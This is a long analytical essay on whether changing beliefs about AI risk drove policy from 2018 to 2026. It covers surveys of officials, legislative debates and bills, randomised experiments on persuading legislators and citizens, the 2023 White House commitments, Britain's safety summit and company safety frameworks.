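Even if the Twitter users did lead Congress, they were not typical voters. Schiff notes that they were probably younger, more educated, more urban and more often male than the population. They are more like the attentive groups that Congress followed in the study by Barberá and colleagues than like the general public.

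Nearly four times as many of the policymakers' tweets mentioned innovation as mentioned ethics, so the 2018 surge in #AI tweets was a poor sign of growing worry. The data also end three years before ChatGPT brought AI to a much wider public.

### What officials told researchers

Surveys measure officials' views more directly. In Hatz and colleagues' surveys of local American officials, support for regulating AI rose most among Republicans between 2022 and 2023, by 25 points, compared with nine among Democrats.

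Officials' more specific views hardly changed. Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant shift in how officials expected AI to affect jobs, surveillance, democracy or the chance of a great-power war by 2050. They also found no statistically significant shift in support for any particular policy, such as stricter privacy rules or a requirement that AI systems be safe and fair. Officials apparently became much keener on regulation in general without changing what they expected of particular harms or deciding what the regulation should contain.

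Part of that stability may come from the survey's design. Each official saw only five of the 15 policy questions, so each question had about 170 answers a year. A sample that small could easily miss a change of less than about ten points.

Officials did appear to become more pessimistic about AI's overall effect up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected it to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. This question was also part of an experiment within the survey, which makes the two years harder to compare, but a 20-point rise in pessimism is large. It suggests that officials formed a general sense of danger before they changed their minds about specific harms.

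Support for regulation had risen by the second survey, which took place before the White House announced the companies' commitments in July 2023. But these officials ran counties, towns and cities, and 57% thought their own government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. More than half felt too poorly informed to make such decisions. Their answers are better evidence of what American politicians thought than of why the White House acted. The two surveys also drew separate samples, so they cannot show whether any individual official changed position.

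State legislators have more power over AI companies. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 as a follow-up to an earlier email experiment. Of the 129 who answered, 65% thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait. 73% chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over the statement that its benefits were tremendous and its risks would not be hard to address.

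Only about 2% of the legislators replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Still, Hatz and colleagues also found majority support for regulation among local officials in the spring of 2022. Together, the two surveys suggest that many politicians wanted AI rules before ChatGPT existed. Its release may have made them more willing to act.

Neither survey measured how likely officials thought a catastrophe was. An official worried about biased hiring software and one worried about human extinction could both have agreed that AI's risks were a major concern. The surveys therefore cannot show whether or when fear of catastrophe spread among American politicians.

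### The same concern, different votes

Republican and Democratic legislators were about equally worried about AI, but they disagreed about how government should respond. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called the social and ethical risks a major concern. Formal government regulation was the preference of 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans, most of whom favoured less formal oversight. Support for building up the government's AI expertise was also about 31 points lower among Republicans.

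Jacobson and colleagues then traced how four sets of state proposals became law between 2019 and 2022.

| State and year | What the law did | How legislators voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened software that assesses defendants before trial to public inspection | Unanimously in favour |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers tell applicants, and get their consent, before AI reviews their video interviews | Both parties in favour |
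| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers that rely only on AI to choose interviewees report applicants' race | A small group of Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Republicans divided |

The Idaho bill began as a measure against racial bias and would have required proof that the software was free of it. Opponents in the legislature denied that such bias existed. The sponsor, a Republican named Greg Chaney, began arguing instead that nobody could see how the software reached its conclusions. After an amendment removed the proof requirement, the bill passed unanimously. Legislators did not need to agree on how AI was dangerous to support a bill that required only openness.

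Commercial interests mattered in Idaho too. The software could lead courts to release more defendants without bail, which threatened companies that sell bail insurance. The head of their trade association, the American Bail Coalition, played a central part in drafting and amending the bill. The industry had a financial reason to make its arguments about risk. It helped write rules on AI, whereas interest-based theories usually lead people to expect businesses to resist such rules.

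The two Colorado laws suggest that experts can sometimes prevent a split between the parties. No academics testified on the insurance bill, which set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and the only two witnesses against it came from the security technology industry. In the survey, legislators of both parties had ranked academics second among the seven groups they would listen to on AI's ethical and social effects.

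That fits Haas's account of how experts influence policy, but the two Colorado bills differed in other ways. The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, and it regulated public bodies instead of private companies. The facial recognition industry was also young and had little experience of lobbying.

All of these proposals became law, so they are not evidence of which disputes defeat AI bills. But concern about AI was not enough to predict how a legislator would vote on them. Early agreement on mild rules can also hide disagreement, as Jacobson and colleagues point out. Some Democrats probably supported disclosure as a step towards stronger regulation, while some Republicans may have supported it to avoid stronger regulation.

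### Debates before and after ChatGPT

Debate transcripts cover more countries and years than the surveys do. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the United States Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release, mostly because members talked more about ethics and regulation.

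Four legislatures that answer to different voters all began talking much more about AI after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than four separate changes in national opinion. But transcripts alone cannot show whether ChatGPT influenced politicians directly or by alarming their voters.

Legislators' priorities on AI still varied by legislature. Suter and colleagues found that American members emphasised defence, Singapore's emphasised innovation and the workforce, and the European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance. Swiss members said less about AI and mostly discussed regulation. The release of ChatGPT can explain the timing of these debates but not their different emphases, which probably reflect existing interests and institutions in each jurisdiction.

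Even the content of the European Parliament's debate on AI seems to have changed little. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by CAIS, a German institute for internet research, summarises Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer's study of the Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024. They looked for recurring narratives, noting who appeared as a hero or beneficiary and whether the documents presented AI as something governments could control. The main narratives, including confidence that coordinated rules could govern AI effectively, stayed largely the same after ChatGPT's release.

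The two findings are compatible, because members could talk about AI far more often while describing it in much the same way. Members were discussing AI's harms before the AI Act became law. *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023) analysed hearings of the Parliament's special committee on AI for members' views on bias, discrimination and regulation. If most members already believed that AI needed rules, ChatGPT could have affected the law without changing their minds, by showing them a kind of system that their draft did not fully cover.

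The law article *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026) argues that beliefs have an especially strong influence on AI regulation because the technology is new and poorly understood, so policymakers fall back on familiar stories. The European evidence fits the idea that people interpret new systems through old stories. But a story that stayed the same from 2020 to 2024 cannot explain why the Parliament rewrote its provisions on general-purpose AI in 2023 in particular.

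In Sweden, politicians took little part in the public argument about AI risk. Bruinsma and colleagues sorted 74 newspaper opinion articles by whether the central argument concerned a present or near-term risk, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk. Politicians wrote none of the eleven articles about long-term or existential risk, and most of the articles they did write made no argument about risk.

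Academics wrote eight of the 11 opinion articles on long-term risk, but a single mathematician wrote four of those eight. None of the computer scientists made long-term risk a central argument. Bruinsma and colleagues describe an academic elite as leading the debate, but very few academics led it on existential risk. If Swedish politicians came to worry about extinction, it was not because of a consensus among the country's computer scientists expressed in the opinion pages.

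### From debates to bills

Introducing a bill takes more effort than talking about AI, so the number of bills is a somewhat stronger sign of legislators' interest. American states introduced nearly 150 AI bills from 2019 to 2022, according to Jacobson and colleagues. Hatz and colleagues cite a count of 191 in 2023 alone. They also report that AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023.

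State legislators continued to introduce more AI bills, from 634 in 2024 to 1,208 in 2025, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* by the policy-tracking firm MultiState. The number that became law rose more slowly, from 99 to 144, so the share of bills enacted fell from about 16% to 12%. Counting only the bills introduced would make state policy appear to be changing about twice as fast as it had the year before.

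Debate also grew in other countries, though less sharply. *Policy and Governance* (2025), part of a yearly report by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), shows that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose 21%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024.

Most of the state bills had little to do with frontier models. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* reviewed more than 1,000 of them and found that the most common subject, with 223 bills, was how public bodies govern AI. A legislator who wants rules for a welfare agency's software may never have thought about whether AI could escape human control, so the total number of AI bills is a poor measure of whether politicians fear a catastrophe.

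Attention in Congress did not produce a general AI law either. The number of federal AI bills doubled in 2023, but the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that by June 2025 Congress had not given any agency broad authority to regulate AI. It had mostly passed narrower provisions.

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) reports that state legislatures then passed a record number of AI bills while the federal government turned towards deregulation. National opinion cannot explain both trends, because state and federal politicians answer to the same Americans. The split is more likely due to differences in party control, in how easily each legislature can pass a bill, and in who lobbies it. Many state legislators may also have acted because Congress had not.

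At the end of 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Even so, state legislators went on to introduce more AI bills than ever, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report in *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*.

Not all of the people who draft federal laws shared the president's view of the states. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid for AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional staff polled favoured a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules over a single set of federal rules. Aides may have given that answer because they feared AI, distrusted federal agencies, or wanted their own states to keep control.

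## Experiments on whether changing beliefs changes decisions

It is hard to tell from surveys, tweets and speeches whether changes in belief cause changes in policy, because an event such as ChatGPT's release could have caused both. An experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who receives some information. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of 1,000 legislators and briefs those who get heads. Both groups have seen the same chatbots, read the same news and heard from similar voters. If the briefed legislators then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the briefing caused the difference.

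Random assignment shows which way causation runs only for the step the researcher randomises. For worry about AI to produce a law, people have to come across an argument, believe it, want something done and act on that, and enough officials have to agree with them. For example, an email that gets legislators to click on a link may not change any of their votes.

### Emails and briefings for legislators

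In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). Some offices received expert information and a fact sheet. Others received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website.

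The experiment measured engagement, defined as clicking on a link to further material, or registering for or attending a webinar about AI. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10% of the control offices had engaged, a 28% rise would mean 12.8%. Emails about ethics drew as much engagement as emails about economic competition.

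So state legislators' offices were willing to hear about AI's harms before the public alarm of 2023. But the clicks don't show what anyone believed, since an aide may have clicked out of curiosity. A fact sheet or a news story may also be more tempting to open than an organisation's home page. Too few legislators answered the follow-up survey for it to detect anything but a very large change in their views.

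The appeal of stories is probably not limited to AI. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about substance use, sent to legislators who had already taken an interest in the subject.

Adam Zelizer's experiment measured something closer to an actual decision. In 2015, he worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators concerned with veterans in a Southern state. He prepared briefings on 16 pending bills and discussed four randomly chosen bills with each of about 75 legislators. He then measured cosponsorship, in which a legislator publicly adds their name to a bill. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) found that the briefings raised cosponsorship by 60%. Few legislators cosponsor any given bill, so this was an increase of only about 5 percentage points,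 or one more cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed on a bill.

The content of the briefings mattered, not just the attention they drew to a bill. One bill contained a drafting error, and legislators who heard about the error were less likely to cosponsor or vote for it. The briefings also divided legislators further, because they persuaded only those already inclined to agree. Briefings on AI could likewise widen the gap between the parties over regulation.

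### Who delivers the information

The following year, a staff member of the same veterans' group and an outside campaigner, himself a disabled veteran, gave identical information to different legislators. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) compares the two messengers. It also reports three experiments with professional lobbyists in a Northern state that measured whether legislators tweeted their support.

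| Experiment | Support in the control group | Support after information from a lobbyist or campaigner | Support after a staff briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, veterans' bills, cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% | 26.7% |
| 2016, education funding, tweets | 2.9% | 1.4% | – |
| 2017, education funding, tweets | 3.4% | 2.4% | – |
| 2018, student aid, tweets | 0% | 0% | – |

None of the small differences between the lobbyists' groups and the control groups was statistically significant. The staff briefings happened to cover more popular bills, and the staff member's advantage shrank to about 4 points once Camp and colleagues adjusted for this. So few legislators tweeted that the Northern experiments could easily have missed a small effect.

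Since the campaigner and the staff member gave the same information, the most likely reason for the difference is that legislators trusted the staff member more. That fits Haas's claim that experts influence officials in ways that interest groups cannot. Officials may therefore discount a warning about AI from a company or a campaign group, but take the same warning more seriously from their own advisers. The result is some evidence against the theory that organised interests decide policy, because information alone did not win these lobbyists visible support. However, the experiments did not test donations, threats to fund an opponent, or private influence over a bill's wording.

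### When officials changed what they did

Another experiment gave legislators information about their voters rather than about a policy. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico residents about a proposed tax rebate before a special session in 2008. They sent half of the 70 members of the state's lower house the results for their own districts. Members who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents' opinion than those who did not.

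This experiment is direct evidence for electoral responsiveness, because the outcome was a recorded vote and the groups differed systematically only in what legislators knew about their voters. It also suggests that public opinion can fail to influence policy because officials misjudge it. But a tax rebate is easy to understand, and each member received a figure for their own district just before voting. A national poll showing support for "more AI regulation" gives a legislator much less useful information, especially if few voters would base their vote on the issue.

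The best experimental evidence of effects on policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs when they learned the findings. In the other, the researchers told mayors about studies showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters.

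Each Brazilian municipality made its own decision, so Hjort and colleagues could count how many adopted the policy with and without the information. Most experiments on legislation can't measure an effect like this. If a researcher briefs half the members of one parliament, the parliament still passes only one law, with no second parliament for comparison.

A reminder letter is also an unusually easy policy to adopt. It is cheap, brings in money and has few organised opponents, and a mayor can introduce it without winning over a legislature. A rule that could delay a company's most valuable product has none of these advantages. In addition, one experiment measured belief and the other measured adoption, so some mayors in the second may have adopted the letter because the session reminded them of an idea they already liked.

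In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu studied a more ambitious attempt to change officials' beliefs. Between 1976 and 1999, almost half of America's federal judges attended an intensive economics course founded by the legal scholar Henry Manne. Judges were not assigned to the course at random, but it often had more applicants than places and admitted them in the order they applied, so when a judge attended was partly a matter of luck. The researchers compared each judge's decisions before and after attending with those of judges who had not yet gone.

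After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often, favoured laxer enforcement of competition law and imposed longer criminal sentences. The study is a quasi-experiment, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned judges to the course at random. A judge might have applied because their views were already changing, although the results were similar after adjusting for characteristics that predicted when judges attended.

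Unlike most people who decide AI policy, the judges had jobs for life and could act on a new belief without asking voters or party leaders. The course also makes it hard to separate the influence of ideas from that of interests, because companies and conservative foundations helped pay for it and may have affected the law by changing what judges believed.

### Arguments that change citizens' beliefs

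Members of the public can also change their minds about extinction, at least briefly. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about the danger of superintelligent AI. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

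Participants chose from seven ranges to estimate how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, but the mean rose by only about six points, and 61% of participants did not change their answer. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

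The survey had no control group. A comparable audience that heard a lecture on another subject might also have given higher answers the second time, though that would not easily explain why newcomers moved so much more than experts. More likely, people who had just spent an hour with a persuasive speaker felt some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. They had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and 93% of them already thought that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

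In a randomised experiment reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Prominent warnings like the open letters of 2023 could therefore have raised public concern, even if ChatGPT's release had already raised it.

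### Arguments that make citizens willing to act

The arguments that raise concern may not be the ones that make people act. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about AI's harms on 3,467 British adults in March 2026. In Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), the group reports that arguments about AI's environmental effects produced the greatest willingness to act, scoring 100 on the trial's index, and arguments about extinction produced the least, scoring 14. Job losses scored 58, although they are the harm that people mention most often without prompting.

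These scores show relative standing rather than numbers of people, so they don't mean that seven times as many people would join an environmental campaign as an extinction campaign. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but we can't tell from that total how many would have signed without reading any of the arguments. Anger was the emotion most strongly linked to action. However, the researchers randomised arguments rather than emotions, so people who were already inclined to campaign may just be quicker to get angry.

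Social Change Lab's funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent donors. That fund now supports groups organising around data centres and AI, so an independent repeat of the trial would be valuable. The environmental result already has some independent support. In a 2025 experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur and co-authors found that negative information about AI's environmental impact raised support for regulating it, and that the choice of messenger made little difference.

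Messages about extinction also came last in an American study, but the other harms ranked differently. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had 1,063 people compare 18 messages on six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. The study didn't include messages about the environment, so its results don't show whether they would have done better than those about jobs.

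Forced choices show which message people prefer, but not whether any message has an effect. Four messages that would persuade 12%, 11%, 10% and 9% of readers to write to their representative could rank in the same order as four that would persuade 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%. People would have to choose a winner even if no message would persuade anyone. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people who cared deeply about jobs rarely saw job loss as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That might explain why jobs came first in the American ranking but did less well when Social Change Lab measured willingness to act.

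Extinction did poorly in both studies, and this is hard to dismiss because they used different methods in different countries. One explanation is that extinction feels remote. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested whether making a risk feel closer changes what people want from government. In two experiments, on science funding and on attacks against satellites, an AI system helped people write a story about their own lives under a different policy. Writing the story made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's text did, by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary) on science funding and by a similar 0.38 on satellites. But attitudes to policy moved more than three times as far on satellites (0.54 standard deviations) as on science funding (0.16).

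People may also accept that a danger is real and do nothing because they think government won't listen. Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*, ran an online experiment with about 6,000 people on the Inflation Reduction Act, an American climate law. Facts about the law barely strengthened people's belief that government responds to citizens, and did not lead them to do more for the climate. A short fictional film about campaigners who helped get the law passed strengthened that belief much more, and raised donations to lobbying organisations by 19%. If the same is true of AI, a campaign that only convinces people of the danger may worry many of them but lead very few to press government to act.

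A short text in a survey doesn't reproduce the effect of real events well. For example, AI quickly rose among Americans' priorities after the prominent warnings of September 2026. Even if extinction arguments rank last when people read them alone, they might still change opinion when famous scientists repeat them for weeks.

### From a changed mind to a law

Even when persuasion works, it may not change the outcome. If a bill needs 51 votes and briefings win it five new supporters, it still fails if it started with fewer than 46. One bill on which Zelizer briefed legislators would have protected scholarships for students training as military officers. He recalled in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) that it was popular in principle but failed because it cost money.

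Experiments can also understate the effect of information. In Zelizer's work, briefing a legislator also made their officemates more likely to cosponsor the bill, by about 60% as much as briefing them directly would have. When information spreads to some of the control group like this, the difference between the groups shrinks. On the other hand, experiments usually present only one side, while a legislator considering a real bill on frontier models would probably hear from both safety researchers and the companies it would regulate.

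Citizens who act may also want something other than rules for frontier models. Seattle adopted a moratorium on new data centres after residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails, according to Waging Nonviolence. Such a moratorium can satisfy people worried about water and electricity without requiring any company to test its models for dangerous abilities.

How long the effects need to last depends on who has changed their mind. Kestin and Soares repeated their survey as soon as the event ended, so the newcomers' alarm may have faded within days. A voter persuaded in March must stay persuaded until November to affect an election, but a mayor has to be convinced only until she adopts the policy, which may then remain in force after she has forgotten the research. Brief alarm could therefore have a lasting effect if it reached officials who were about to make a decision.

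Researchers could adapt the Brazilian design to AI by briefing officials in a random half of US states and counting how many of those states passed a law on frontier models. But there are only 50 states. If ten of the 25 briefed states passed a law and five of the other 25 did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten.

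## Voluntary commitments by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Companies can make promises quickly, so a voluntary commitment usually follows the decision behind it sooner than a law does. Several officials who worked on the 2023 commitments have also described what worried them at the time. Their accounts partly cover the months between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023.

### From laughter to a deal in under four months

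At a White House briefing on 30 March 2023, a reporter quoted a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had warned that without an indefinite pause in AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die". People in the room laughed, including the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre. In early June, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* contrasted the laughter with a new federal plan that called for research on the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks.

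The change of attitude was probably smaller than this contrast suggests. In the White House transcript, Jean-Pierre laughs partly at the reporter's dramatic delivery, and she repeatedly says that a "comprehensive process" on AI is already under way. She also mentions the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles that predates ChatGPT's release. A federal research plan usually takes more than two months to write, so officials may have started drafting this one before that exchange.

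| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The White House publishes the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | Jeff Zients becomes President Biden's chief of staff |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter |
| 30 March 2023 | Jean-Pierre says that work on AI policy is under way |
| 4 May 2023 | White House officials meet four AI chief executives |
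| 24 May 2023 | British prime minister Rishi Sunak meets three AI chief executives |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make eight commitments to the White House |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first safety framework |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |

The work behind the July commitments began before the extinction statement and probably before the pause letter. Diamond, in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, describes a demonstration of ChatGPT for Biden in the Oval Office in early April. By then, senior staff had regarded AI as a top priority for weeks. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, puts the same demonstration in March. The pause letter may still have added to the pressure.

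Pew's surveys are too far apart to show whether the public became alarmed before officials did. Officials were at work months before Pew recorded the rise in concern, but they could have been reacting to public worry they had read about in the news, or anticipating it.

### What worried the White House

Officials mostly attribute the White House's action to the release of ChatGPT. *Biden's legacy on AI policy* (Shivaram, 2024) reports that Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, said the administration was under pressure after the release and moved fast. Officials also regretted how slowly government had responded to social media. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) quotes Zients drawing that lesson on the day of the July announcement: "we cannot chase this technology".

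Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, ran the administration's AI strategy. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, he met Tristan Harris and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology that spring. They told him society had lost its "first battle with AI" over social media. Reed says the meeting strengthened his belief that generative AI could shake the foundations of American life.

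The meeting strengthened a belief Reed already held. He had helped set up Harris's organisation in 2018, and in 2020 he co-wrote an essay attacking Silicon Valley's chief executives as irresponsible. Early in 2021 he handed a colleague a handwritten list of technology problems to work on, with AI at the bottom. ChatGPT seems to have raised the salience of AI for Reed more than it changed his opinion of technology companies. His choice of advisers fits Haas's point about politicians who consult like-minded experts.

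Reed also had a method ready. In 2018 he had helped negotiate a California privacy law that both campaigners and technology companies could accept, and he came to think that government and campaigners could get the industry to write new rules for itself. Congress then failed to pass a national privacy law in 2022, which made the White House look like the place where technology policy could still be made. Reed's case is close to Kingdon's account, in which solutions exist before an event creates the chance to use them.

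White House officials worried mainly about deception and crime rather than extinction. Reed said voice cloning kept him up at night, and that the White House was as worried about scammers as about home-made biological weapons. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and Reed told the Associated Press that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" (Fortune, 2023). These interviews took place after the decisions, and officials like to appear quick and far-sighted. But they had little reason to hide a fear of extinction once famous scientists had voiced it.

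People who took catastrophic risk more seriously also had links to the administration. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* traces connections between the think tank CSET and officials including Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan. CSET received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Matheny and Buchanan joined the government around early 2021. Their presence might help explain why the commitments covered biosecurity, but it can't explain why the administration sought them in 2023 rather than two years earlier.

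### Companies as co-authors

Officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google on 4 May. The White House (2023) summary of the meeting lists three main topics: openness about AI systems, testing them, and protecting them from attackers. The July commitments covered all three, which means that much of their outline existed almost four weeks before the extinction statement.

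MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility* reports that Biden told the AI companies' chief executives he hoped they could "educate us" about what society most needed for its protection. His staff asked them to come back in a month with ideas for rules, and Reed's office worked with them on a document setting out what they might accept. Former president Barack Obama helped with preparations for companies to sign up, according to an NBC News report relayed by The Blaze.

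Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models. They applied mostly to models more powerful than any then on the market, so the companies promised little about the products they were already selling. Critics called the commitments toothless, and officials replied that they were what they could get in a month.

Fear of regulation probably helped persuade the companies to negotiate. They knew that the administration was preparing an executive order, and a senior official had told CNN in June that the government would use "appropriate methods" to make companies keep their promises. A company that helps write a voluntary promise may also influence the law that replaces it. But the threat of regulation was limited, because the privacy bill had just shown how hard it was for Congress to pass rules for technology companies.

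Wang, Huang and colleagues later scored 16 companies, including some that had joined since July, on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 54%. Another version of the study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, gives an average of 52% overall and 17% for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

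A company with a low score may still have kept its promise, since companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. But a company has less reason to spend money on keeping its word if nobody outside can check. In the first year, companies tested their models more and improved methods of labelling AI-generated content, according to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. It was unclear how much of this they would have done without the commitments.

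### Sunak and the extinction warning

The British government came to take the risk of extinction more seriously than the White House did. In March 2023 a British government policy paper on AI described existential risk as "high impact, low probability". On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats, according to their joint statement, reported in Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits*.

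TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of the meeting who say that Sunak asked the three men why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That sounds like the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety published six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen an advance copy, or the two people may have confused separate conversations. The joint statement is better evidence than their memories, and it shows that Sunak was aware of the subject before the extinction statement became public.

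Hassabis also briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). Another adviser, Matt Clifford, was an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies. TIME reports that he helped design the government's work with them that spring. In June, Sunak told a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about "the most extreme risks of all". Unlike the White House officials, he openly gave expert warnings as a reason for policy.

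Comparing the two governments partly tests whether experts had any influence beyond that of the technology. Officials in Washington and London had seen the same chatbots, and both had met Altman and Amodei. Reed had also listened to critics of social media, and Sunak to Hassabis and Clifford. Each government worried most about the dangers its own advisers emphasised. That suggests advice can influence which risks a government takes up, even when a new technology determines when it acts. However, Sunak and Reed may have chosen to listen to people whose views suited them.

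Britain also stood to gain from working on AI safety. A few days before the summit at Bletchley Park, Clifford wrote that the country's leadership on AI safety was already attracting talent and investment from leading AI companies. A prime minister who wanted an international role for Britain could have hosted the summit without being very afraid of AI.

At Bletchley, Sunak announced that AI companies would give governments early access to their models, though Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, noted that there were few details. The companies had agreed to this in principle in May, and difficult negotiations followed. British officials asked for the model weights, but the companies refused, so the officials settled for testing the models through a chat interface. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests.

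By January 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release, which no government had been able to do in early 2023. But the companies decided how much access the institute got. British officials concluded that maintaining good relations with the companies mattered more than pressing for access to model weights, because the institute could do nothing without their cooperation. Official concern helped create the programme and the companies' bargaining power limited it, so the expert and interest-based theories each explain part of the outcome.

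### Safety frameworks and the Seoul promises

The heads of AI companies had worried about catastrophe for years before their companies wrote rules about it. Altman wrote in a 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, about how AI systems could cause accidents. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Because the belief had been in place for eight years, it can help explain why these companies wrote frameworks, but not why they did so in 2023.

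Government deadlines better explain when companies published their safety policies. Anthropic published its policy six weeks before the Bletchley summit, and the British government asked leading companies to set out their policies before that summit. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul announcement, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the ten days before the Paris summit ended. Better models alone would not explain why companies finished just before international meetings, though they may have made the work seem more urgent.

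Companies kept the Seoul promise unevenly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, listed 12 companies with published frameworks by March 2025. Ten were among the 16 original signers, so six had missed the deadline. The signers had also agreed at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they set themselves. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* noted that no binding American rule ensured that companies would follow through.

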